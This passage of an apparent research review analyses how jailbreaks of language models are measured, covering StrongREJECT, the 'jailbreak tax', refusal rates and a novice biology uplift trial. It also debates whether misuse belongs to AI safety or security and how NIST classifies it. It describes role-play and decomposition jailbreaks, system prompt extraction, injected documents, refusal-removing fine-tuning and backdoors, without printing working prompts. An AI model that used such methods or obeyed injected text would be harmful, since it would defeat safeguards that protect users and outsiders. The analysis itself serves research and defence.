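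This scoring comes closer to measuring whether an answer is usable than a yes-or-no judgement does, but a convincing answer can be false. A detailed poison recipe with one wrong ingredient might get full marks and still be useless. The judge's instructions also favour the attacker slightly. The version printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) says to "err on the side of giving higher scores" and to choose 5 when hesitating between 4 and 5.

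StrongREJECT cannot measure uplift, because Souly and colleagues chose 313 requests that a person with internet access could answer well in less than an hour. This made the answers easier to check and avoided publishing anything dangerous, but it also means a jailbreak can get a perfect score by eliciting only information that people could quickly find themselves.

Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on three models and found that most did not produce high-quality answers. They suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable, so they tried them on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, where any difference between jailbreaks had to come from the quality of the answers. They also added the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

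### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss against known correct answers. Bomb instructions are hard to check, so the researchers used system prompts or fine-tuning to make models refuse harmless questions about biology and mathematics, then jailbroke them. They also reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly refused without further training. To rule out mistakes caused by the strange wording itself, they wrote matching problems about things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those the model could solve in this form.

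They define the tax as

(BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

BaseUtil is the share of questions the unrestricted model answers correctly. JailUtil is the share of correct answers among the questions the jailbroken model answers. Excluding refusals separates an attack's effect on accuracy from its ability to get an answer.

The tax varied greatly among the eight jailbreaks. On school maths with Llama 3.1 70B, the automated jailbreak PAIR had a tax of 91%, cutting accuracy from the unrestricted model's 93.9% to about 8%. Adding an instruction to the system prompt that cancelled the ban did not lower accuracy, so the loss is not inevitable. PAIR got past Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusals in over 99% of cases, and the jailbreaks lowered that model's accuracy by up to 26%.

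One problem asked how much more one worker would earn than another after 20 shipments. When the cargo was legal, the model gave the right answer, 20 kilograms. When the cargo was contraband, it refused, and after a jailbreak it gave a detailed explanation that ended in the wrong answer, 7 kilograms. A judge looking for refusals or policy violations would count this jailbreak as a success, even though the answer would mislead a smuggler who relied on it.

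Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy. Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that the strongest Claude models lost much less accuracy than the weakest. The methods may explain some of the disagreement. PAIR may make the question less clear when rewriting it, even though Nikolić and colleagues told it to change only the context. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and reported the best result from ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker might do.

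The later result is the better guide for current models. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested lowered the accuracy of the most capable model, Opus 4.6, by only 2%. It got 92 to 100% of 25 forbidden biology requests past Anthropic's filters on three Claude models. Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on tasks that need reasoning than on recalling facts, and the average loss was 40% in a preliminary test on an agent's task. An attacker may therefore get accurate facts from a jailbroken model but still have trouble using it for a long operation. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on such losses when arguing that a model is safe to release.

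### How well current safeguards hold

Developers' published tests mostly measure refusals and policy violations. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not show how many of the answers the models did give would have helped an intruder.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions do not break the safety policies. This measures policy violations better than a refusal rate does, because a model that doesn't refuse a dangerous question may still give only harmless general advice.

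For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI used a fixed list of prompts that attacking models had designed against earlier GPT models, so older models were likely to do badly. Half the prompts, though, came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. The tests ran without the filters that protect OpenAI's public products, so ordinary users should find jailbreaking harder than the results suggest.

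Other tests in the system card let an attacker adjust its strategy to the model's replies. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. A model that failed 8.5% of single attempts would pass a ten-attempt test with probability 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a model that resists one wording may also resist similar ones.

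A model that refused every request would score perfectly on all these tests but be useless. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 therefore reports two results together. The model responded harmlessly to harmful single-turn requests at a high rate, and its rate of refusing harmless requests was among the lowest of any recent model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how much work an attack takes. AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so the existence of one does not distinguish between these systems. But the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), also from AISI, describes an increase of about this size, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

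Davies also reports that jailbreaking a model took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with public weights were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A model's general capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvements to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models.

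AISI later spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Needing six hours of expert work may deter a casual attacker, but a criminal group could easily do that work and then reuse the jailbreak.

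### 153 novices in a laboratory

None of these tests shows whether a model helps somebody do something in the physical world. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

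Participants had access to a fully equipped laboratory and were taught safety but not laboratory methods. They had to work out how to do each task and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

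Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), but the small numbers leave room for a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the group without models to succeed. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

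There were signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them (p = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated that models increase success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, where values below 1 would mean that models hinder people.

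The participants' difficulties show why a usable answer can fail to produce uplift. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have noticed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety classifiers, so their results show roughly what novices could do with mid-2025 models without those filters. For those novices and models, average uplift on a task was probably modest, and strong scores on biology tests predicted laboratory success poorly. The results do not show how hard it would be to get past the classifiers.

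The trial cannot show that current models give equally little help. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in August 2025. Later models may make fewer errors, and people may have become better at using them. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who could catch a model's mistakes, or agents connected to laboratory software. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. But they gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

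### When the output is the harm

The four outcomes form a natural sequence when the prohibited content is instructions, which do damage only if somebody can follow them. They fit abusive material much less well, because the output itself can be the harm. If the 100 invented requests had been for threatening letters, all 30 policy-violating outputs could frighten whoever received them. It would make little sense to ask which 9 were "correct", and it would not matter that the user could have written the same letter without a chatbot.

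The jailbreak tax, the loss of capability that a jailbreak can cause, is irrelevant to abusive material, because a model that has become worse at biology can still write a cruel message. StrongREJECT includes harassment and sexual content among its six categories, but a vague, badly written insult may get a low score and still hurt its reader. It is more useful to count the violating outputs and the people they target, and to check whether anyone shares them.

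A model can give a harasser uplift by writing a thousand different messages in the time a person takes to write one. This uplift comes from speed and quantity rather than information, so testing whether each message was available elsewhere would miss it.

### Three attacks ranked twice

The choice of outcome affects which attacks a taxonomy treats as serious. Suppose the researcher who tested the role-play jailbreak also tests a prompt that makes the chatbot swear and a decomposition attack, which asks only harmless-looking subquestions. The figures are again invented.

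| Attack, tried 100 times | Attempts that produce a policy-violating output | Attempts that give the user a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chatbot swear | 95 | 0 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 30 | 2 |
| Harmless-looking subquestions | 0 | 5 |

If the attacker wants policy-violating content, the swearing prompt is the most successful attack and the subquestions fail, but the order is reversed if the attacker wants to enable harm. The four outcomes are not always successive steps, since the subquestions enable harm without breaking the policy.

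NIST's misuse category is closer to the first ranking, because it requires the attacker to get around a restriction but doesn't require harm. The category might still include the subquestions, since splitting up a question to avoid a filter arguably gets around a restriction on the system's use, but they would not rank above the swearing prompt.

A goal defined by harm would be hard to apply at the time of an attack. A developer can check an answer against its policy within seconds, but Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and 153 people to get an uncertain estimate of uplift. A harm-based goal would also need a separate count for abusive material. Without one, an attack that produced 95 threatening letters would score zero, the same as the swearing prompt.

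A more practical approach is therefore to judge whether a jailbreak has worked by whether the output violates policy, and to assess its danger separately. CVSS, the severity score for software flaws, does not account for whether an answer is accurate or available elsewhere. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. If that system measures only how reliably an attack gets past refusals, it could rate the swearing prompt highest of the three.

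## Is content misuse a matter of AI safety or AI security?

Jailbreaking could count as a matter of AI security because it involves an attacker, or of AI safety because most of the harm falls on people outside the system. People distinguish the two fields mainly by whether anyone intended the harm, what needs protecting, and which methods work against the problem.

Suppose two people use the same role-play jailbreak on the same chatbot. One gets instructions for making a nerve agent, and the other gets a threatening letter to send to a former partner.

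| Criterion | Nerve agent instructions | Threatening letter |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Security | Security, unless the user is a novelist |
| What needs protecting | Security when the safeguard fails, safety if somebody is poisoned | Security when the safeguard fails, safety when the letter frightens somebody |
| Method | Mostly security, because one success may be enough | Mostly safety, because every letter prevented helps |

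### Accidents and adversaries

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish the two by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. They define AI security as the system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, which preserves its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

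They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might change the message by accident, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob recalculates it to check that it matches. Eve might make exactly the same change deliberately, but the checksum would not reveal it, because she can calculate a new one for the altered message. Against Eve, Alice needs a code calculated with a secret key that only she and Bob have.

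By this test, jailbreaks belong to security. Lin and colleagues' examples of misuse in a security context include an attacker who bypasses a model's safety filters to make it write malicious code or disinformation. For chatbots, they list jailbreaking under security and toxic output caused by alignment failures under safety. They also list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety, so the same nerve agent recipe could fall under safety or security, depending on how the user got it.

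The test is harder to apply when the user means no harm. A novelist who jailbreaks the chatbot to get a threatening letter for a crime story intends to defeat the safeguard but not to frighten anyone. Lin and colleagues' definition of security would cover the novelist because it requires only an intentional attack, but their explanation of it would not, because it refers to malicious actors with harmful purposes.

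A plain request for prohibited content may fit neither category. Someone who simply asked Grok to undress a classmate did not attack Grok's data, algorithms or operations. The user did intend the harm, so this is a safety failure only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse often falls where safety and security overlap.

Under their definition, security preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability, but they do not explain which of these a jailbreak violates.

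Not everyone accepts the intent test. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "safety" to include preventing people from using AI for "nefarious purposes". Under that definition, both the nerve agent and the threatening letter are safety problems. Lin and colleagues consider this broad definition useful for public discussion but too vague for choosing defences.

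### Protecting the world or the system

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) draws on the older field of safety engineering, which covers systems such as aircraft and industrial controls. In Khlaaf's account, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means preventing the surroundings from harming the system. The poisoned person and the frightened former partner are part of the surroundings, so harm to them is a safety matter even though someone intended it.

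*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) makes a similar distinction and applies it to jailbreaks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests serves safety because it protects the world from the model, while protecting those refusals against jailbreaks is security because it protects part of the system from an attacker. The paper classifies a jailbreak as an attack on the integrity of the safeguard, so a successful jailbreak is a security failure that may lead to a safety failure.

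The distinction between safety and security helps clarify a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics had argued that the practical danger was small because jailbroken models gave naive and impractical instructions for bombs. Qi and colleagues replied that breaking the safeguard is a security failure anyway, and that studying it would prepare developers for models that give more dangerous answers. Their reply was partly a prediction in 2024, but it looks stronger now that Zhu and colleagues have found that the most capable Claude models lose very little accuracy when jailbroken.

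The critics' argument never applied to threatening letters, which don't depend on technical accuracy.

Khlaaf also objects to treating alignment as safety. AI researchers often call a model safe if it behaves as its developer intended, but to her the intended behaviour is only a system requirement. Safety engineers also have to ask who might get hurt when the system works as intended. An answer within the permitted outputs P(x) shows that the model followed the rules, but not that the rules prevent harm.

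Khlaaf would start from hazards, conditions that can lead to harm, and assess how severe and how likely each is. To do this, she borrows from automated driving the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For a pharmacy's chatbot, an assessor could similarly specify who will use it and for what, then look for answers that could lead to a customer being poisoned. A general-purpose chatbot has so many possible uses that Khlaaf considers its risks intractable to evaluate without narrowing them down. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

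A jailbreaker can take the pharmacy's chatbot outside its intended conditions, so the assessor still has to think about attackers. Khlaaf accepts this. She treats a threat as one kind of hazard and would include threat modelling in a larger safety assessment. She objects to using it alone because it starts with damage to the system and can miss harm to people.

### Average cases and worst cases

Safety and security researchers also tend to work differently. According to Qi and colleagues, developers usually train refusals by collecting prompts that the model should decline and reducing its average error on them. Let L(f(x)) be the loss when model f responds to prompt x, with a higher loss for a worse response. Training then tries to find the model that achieves

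min over f of E[L(f(x))],

where E is the average over the collected prompts. Security researchers assume that an attacker will choose the prompt, so they want

min over f of max over x of L(f(x)),

where x can be any prompt the attacker is able to send.

Safety and security analyses can give very different results. Suppose only one prompt in a million gets the model to give nerve agent instructions. If users' prompts were random, the average risk would be tiny, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time. Safety engineers often set a maximum probability that a protective device will fail when someone needs it, which makes sense for a valve because no attacker is searching for the conditions that make it fail.

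Method separates the two jailbreaks more clearly than intent does. One correct set of nerve agent instructions could help somebody kill many people, so the developer has to worry about the worst case. Harm from threatening letters adds up more gradually. If people try to get 10,000 letters from a chatbot in a year and simple refusal training stops 90% of the attempts, the training prevents 9,000 letters, even if anyone who learns the role-play can still get one. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation concerned only with determined attackers may neglect simple measures like this.

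Deciding how many failures are acceptable is partly political. Khlaaf and Myers West write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that international efforts have not yet produced agreed risk tolerances for AI, and that setting the acceptable level of harm requires democratic deliberation.

The methods also overlap. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, which is behavioural training for a security purpose. Qi and colleagues report that such training can reduce accuracy on harmless inputs, which may make the model less safe in ordinary use. For example, a developer who makes jailbreaks harder might also make ordinary medical answers slightly less accurate.

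AI companies borrowed the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity, but Khlaaf objects that they use it for a different method. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term came to mean searching a model for harmful outputs and updating the model later, which she would call stress testing. Her criticism is somewhat dated, since developers now also test models against attackers that adapt to the models' replies. But a model's refusal rate still does not measure whether the company would notice a real attack.

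### Two institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on issues such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

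This use of "security" doesn't match any of the three criteria. It covers harm to children as well as to the state, and it doesn't always require an attacker. Ten days later, the government said in a written statement that the institute would be critical to addressing risks that might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government used the word much more narrowly in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which dealt mainly with cyber risks to AI systems and excluded wider safety issues and cyber risks that AI creates. A jailbreak used to get nerve agent instructions is clearly within the institute's scope but could easily fall outside that document's.

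Accounts disagree on how much the institute changed. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. However, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that it had previously focused partly on misinformation and bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* described opposition to the decision. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, interpreted the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security.

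The US institute was also called the AI Safety Institute until 3 June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". FedScoop reported that the institute's main role seemed largely unchanged, since it would still evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of AI systems and be the government's main contact for the industry.

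### Jailbreaks in the European code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) helps developers of these models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, puts resistance to jailbreaks under safety and protection against model theft under security.

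Commitment 5 of the code requires appropriate safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Examples include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and restricting access to vetted users. Commitment 6, on security, requires companies to protect their models and physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. A company must specify which attackers its security measures are meant to stop, such as criminals or its own employees.

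Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, a measure against jailbreakers would be a security measure. The code's distinction is closer to the one between protecting the world and protecting the system, but unlike Qi and colleagues, it doesn't treat the safeguard itself as something for security to protect. The code also classifies vetting users as a safety measure, although a computer security engineer would probably call it access control.

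The classification matters in practice when a company releases a model's weights. The security commitment ends once anyone can download the weights, since nothing is left to steal. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. The safety commitment continues after release, although companies may take into account how they release the model. If the code had put resistance to jailbreaks under security without changing these rules, a company could have escaped that duty by publishing the weights, which is when fine-tuning attacks are easiest.

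The code is less helpful with the threatening letter. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, companies must by default manage four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The nerve agent fits the first. A private threat to one person doesn't obviously fit any, though companies must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose.

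### When a restriction controls speech

Some people think that certain content restrictions have nothing to do with safety or security. When the US institute changed its name, the Department of Commerce quoted its secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He gave no example of a chatbot refusal, so he only implied an argument about jailbreaks.

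A fuller version of the argument might use the example of a cartoonist who asks a chatbot for cruel but lawful jokes about a government minister and is refused because the model's developer considers them disrespectful. The jokes wouldn't injure anybody or damage a computer. By calling the refusal a safety measure, the developer makes a judgement about taste or politics sound like a rule for preventing accidents. If the cartoonist then rewords the request and gets the jokes, NIST's taxonomy can treat this as an attack, because it requires only that the user deliberately got around a technical restriction. Few companies make the most capable models, so if they adopt similar rules, many people will find the same lawful opinions harder to express with the tools they use to write.

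The obvious reply is that this argument doesn't apply to most of the content that governments worry about. Nerve agent instructions can kill people of any political opinion, and a threat to a former partner is meant to frighten her, not to contribute to a debate. A developer's refusal also differs from a government ban, because the cartoonist can still write and publish the jokes without the chatbot. This difference matters less if the government pressed the developer to refuse, or if nearly everyone depends on a few chatbots for writing.

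A security researcher could also reply that whether a safeguard works is a separate question from whether it should exist. Qi and colleagues recommend studying safeguards in this abstract way. But this reply addresses only whether the cartoonist got past a restriction. The developer still has to justify the restriction, and can't do so by pointing out that someone got past it.

The speech objection is therefore valid against some rules but not against restricting content in general. It is a good reason to ask what harm a rule prevents before counting the people who evade it as dangerous. Calling the rules "security" instead of "safety" won't answer the objection, since Lutnick complained about restrictions imposed in the name of security.

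Governments that reject content restrictions may still be interested in what models say. In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

### What the label changes

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Lin and colleagues put jailbreaks under security, and the European code puts resistance to them under safety, but the aim in both cases is for developers to make models harder to jailbreak. The disagreement is only about words if an engineer would do the same work after the labels were swapped. In other cases, the label affects who does the work or whether anyone does it.

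A company may assign refusal training to one team and computer security to another. A jailbreak report can then reach people who have no authority to fix the problem. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now run separate reporting programmes for model safety and conventional security. Problems can also be overlooked, as with medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for device safety, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure manufacturers also considered cybersecurity, and Congress added legal requirements in 2022. Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Meta's Llama 2 technical report, which used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about AI security issues. A word count is weak evidence, but they also note that such reports seldom discussed attacks systematically.

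Research funding can also depend on the label. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a programme that funded defences against adversarial attacks. A researcher who wanted to make a model's refusals more reliable for ordinary users might have applied to the first programme, but a proposal about jailbreaks would have had to go elsewhere.

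Whether content misuse is called a safety or a security problem may also affect how much information about it is kept secret. The United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because information about security could expose its own weaknesses. Such sharing is harder to negotiate across languages, because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). A country that agrees to exchange information about AI "safety" might not expect to share working jailbreaks.

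With jailbreaks, though, the decision to keep a report secret should depend more on what it contains than on whether it is labeled safety or security. A developer can publish how often its model refuses questions about nerve agents without helping anyone make them. But a prompt that reliably defeats the refusals should be kept secret until the developer has dealt with it, whichever team receives the report.

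A developer's legal liability for harm could depend on whether the harm followed an attack. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company that released a model without safeguards might be liable for harm the model caused. If the company had followed best practice and a user got around its safeguards, a court might decide that the user's actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. A woman whose photograph a stranger altered might then have a stronger claim against the developer if the stranger used a plain request rather than a jailbreak. Qi and colleagues stress that this law is unsettled, partly because there is no agreed standard for defending a model against attacks.

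A label can also make it easier to leave out a harm. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" when the UK institute changed its name. Bias is easy to exclude from something called security because a model can be biased without an attacker. But the name alone did not determine the institute's scope, since the institute kept risks that come from the models themselves. The government chose which harms to include, and it could have kept or dropped bias under either name.

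## Is the misuse category a real extension of the triad or a patch?

NIST's misuse category, as redefined in 2025, is mostly a patch that covers a gap in the triad without fitting its scheme. A real extension would add a goal of the same kind as integrity, availability and privacy. The category is still useful because it groups attacks that engineers have to study and defend against in similar ways.

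### Five tests

Five questions seem reasonable to ask of any new attacker goal:

- Property: does it name something the system ought to have, as the other three goals do?
- Coverage: does it capture attacks that the other three miss?
- Consistency: would two analysts put the same case in the same place?
- Defence: does it point to different defences or measurements?
- Revision: does it still mean much the same after someone rewrites the definition?

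The older goals are imperfect categories too, since "integrity" has had both a narrow and a broad meaning. A new goal therefore only has to work about as well as the older ones.

### Eight cases

The table applies the definitions to eight cases. The triad column uses NIST's 2025 wording for the three older goals. The other two columns show whether a case meets the wording of the fourth goal, even if NIST would list it elsewhere. The classifications are this report's interpretation of the definitions, not NIST's.

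| Case | Triad alone | Abuse, January 2024 | Misuse enablement, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak for weapons instructions | Integrity, disputed | Yes | Yes |
| A jailbreak for abusive text | Integrity, disputed | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt extraction | Privacy | Disputed | Disputed |
| An injected document that makes an assistant deceive its user | Integrity | Yes | Disputed |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | Integrity, disputed | Disputed | Yes |
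| A backdoor that disables refusals | Integrity | Disputed | Yes |
| Harmful use of a model with no safeguards | None | Disputed | No |
| Harmful use made of individually permitted answers | Privacy, disputed | Yes | Disputed |

The two jailbreaks violate integrity if the system's intended objectives include refusing. Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe integrity violations more narrowly, as attacks on the accuracy and reliability of outputs that lead to incorrect predictions. Under that description, working weapons instructions do not violate integrity, and neither does a threatening letter, since it is neither correct nor incorrect.

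System prompt extraction clearly compromises privacy. It could also be abuse, since a user who gets a travel assistant to recite its instructions isn't using it for its intended purpose. Whether it enables misuse depends on how well the owner protected the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues report that for certain models a small set of fixed queries, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts. If the owner had no safeguard against such queries, the user did not circumvent one by sending them.

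The injected document is a disputed case of misuse enablement because NIST counts a system prompt as a technical restriction. An outsider who plants a jailbreak that replaces the system prompt with other instructions therefore bypasses a restriction to deceive the user. NIST nevertheless treats this as an integrity attack.

If integrity depends on authorisation, as it does for Siva Kumar and colleagues, it matters who may change a model by fine-tuning it. A customer who pays to fine-tune a model is authorised to modify it, but not to remove its refusals. Under NIST's wording, whether removing them violates integrity depends on whether the original developer's objectives still apply to the altered copy. Under the 2024 definition, removing the refusals may only be preparation for misuse, because the model is not repurposed until somebody uses it.

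The same doubt applies to the backdoor, since the person who plants it may never use the model. But the backdoor is easier to classify under the triad, because the attacker has secretly changed how the model behaves.

The 2024 definition is unclear here because whether a fraudster has repurposed a model depends on what the developer released it for. Fraud repurposes a model built to summarise medical notes, but not one released for any purpose and without safeguards.

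The last case could be someone who builds ransomware by asking a model for harmless functions. Each answer was permitted, so integrity is intact. Together, the answers may amount to a leak in the sense that Glukhov and colleagues measure, but NIST's definition of a privacy compromise covers only restricted information that is part of the system. Under the 2025 definition, splitting up the request to avoid a filter is deliberate circumvention, but simply working on one function at a time isn't, even though both produce the same ransomware.

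In the table, the only case that the triad clearly misses is harmful use of a model with no safeguards, and the 2025 definition misses it too. Any coverage the new goal adds therefore comes from the disputed cells, and depends mainly on how one reads "integrity".

### Arguments for an extension

A jailbreaker, unlike a spammer, is a user the system is meant to serve, so the developer has to help and resist the same person, sometimes in the same conversation.

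This affects which defences make sense. Vassilev and colleagues suggest limiting the damage from injected documents by using several language models with different permissions, or by letting a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. Neither does much against a jailbreak, where the untrusted material is the user's own request. They also suggest banning users whose intentions appear malicious, which is sensible after a jailbreak but could punish the victim of an injection.

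Misuse is also measured differently. A provider knows the exact text of its system prompt, so it can check for theft by comparing the model's output with that text. When a user wants a poison recipe, many different answers could count as a success, so someone has to judge each one. Researchers have also built separate benchmarks, such as JailbreakBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for attacks that use planted text to hijack agents.

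The victim of misuse is often an outsider, and none of the three older goals refers to outsiders. A security team can work through integrity, availability and privacy without asking whether its chatbot might help a user poison somebody. Adding misuse to the list makes the team more likely to ask.

The same techniques also recur whatever content the user wants, so researchers can study them together. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sorts single-turn jailbreaks by how they get past a model's safety controls, using four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. A role-play is classified the same way whether the user wants nerve agent instructions or a threatening letter.

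There is a precedent for adding a goal, too, since privacy was itself a later addition to the machine learning scheme.

However, each of these arguments has a counterexample. In system prompt extraction, the user is also the attacker, yet the attack fits under privacy. Reprogramming a photo service to solve captchas harms outsiders, but Siva Kumar and colleagues classified it without adding a new goal. Vassilev and colleagues say that many techniques generalise across attackers' objectives, and that many jailbreak techniques also work for extracting data. A taxonomy can therefore record shared techniques as a family of methods, separately from goals.

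A stronger argument for a separate misuse category is that it requires different defences, since an engineer needs to know whether to distrust the user or protect them. But knowing who the attacker is mostly settles that, and NIST already separates direct prompting by users from indirect injection by outsiders. The misuse category adds that engineers must also judge content and consider people outside the system.

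### Arguments for a patch

NIST's wording suggests that misuse differs in kind from the other goals. Vassilev and colleagues first sort attacks in their generative taxonomy by the system properties that attackers seek to compromise. They list availability, integrity and privacy, then mention misuse enablement as an "additional category". Misuse enablement describes what an attacker wants to make possible, whereas the other three describe what goes wrong with a system.

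A property should also apply to any system that can have it. Suppose a photo service runs an image classifier with technical restrictions that stop customers from identifying strangers. A customer who gets around those restrictions does much the same thing as someone who jailbreaks a language model. But NIST still lists only three attacker goals for predictive AI, which includes image classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues call misuse enablement "GenAI-specific" in one place and "especially relevant" to generative AI in another, and the second description is easier to defend.

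Another argument for calling the category a patch is that a jailbreak already meets the 2025 definition of an integrity violation if the output lies outside the permitted set P(x). Several recent works avoid adding a fourth goal in this way. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) lists only the three traditional attacker goals and counts making an application "deviate from the application's intended functionality" as an integrity attack. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) puts jailbreaks under a goal called "Integrity Subversion / Safety Bypass", alongside attacks that bias an agent's choice of tools.

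*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the triad as still the most meaningful way to describe both the safety and the security of an AI system, even though the defences for the two may differ. Its version of integrity covers incorrect and unreliable responses, and responses that someone has tampered with to make them useless or harmful.

These works show that a researcher can keep the triad, but each relies on a broad definition of integrity that groups different attacks together. The category "Integrity Subversion / Safety Bypass" covers both wrong outputs that harm a user and forbidden outputs that the user wanted. If jailbreaks are classified as integrity violations, much of the difference between these cases reappears as subtypes of integrity.

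The remaining complaint is that the 2025 category leaves out harm that involves no circumvention, such as the Grok images that came from plain requests and any harmful use of an unrestricted model. Someone could reply that this is reasonable, because a taxonomy of attacks need not list every harm.

But that reply weakens one of the main arguments for treating the category as a real extension. If the category exists to record when attackers defeat a model's restrictions, it cannot also be justified by bringing outside victims into the scheme.

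### Would two analysts agree?

A direct test of consistency would give two analysts the same reports and compare their labels. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa,

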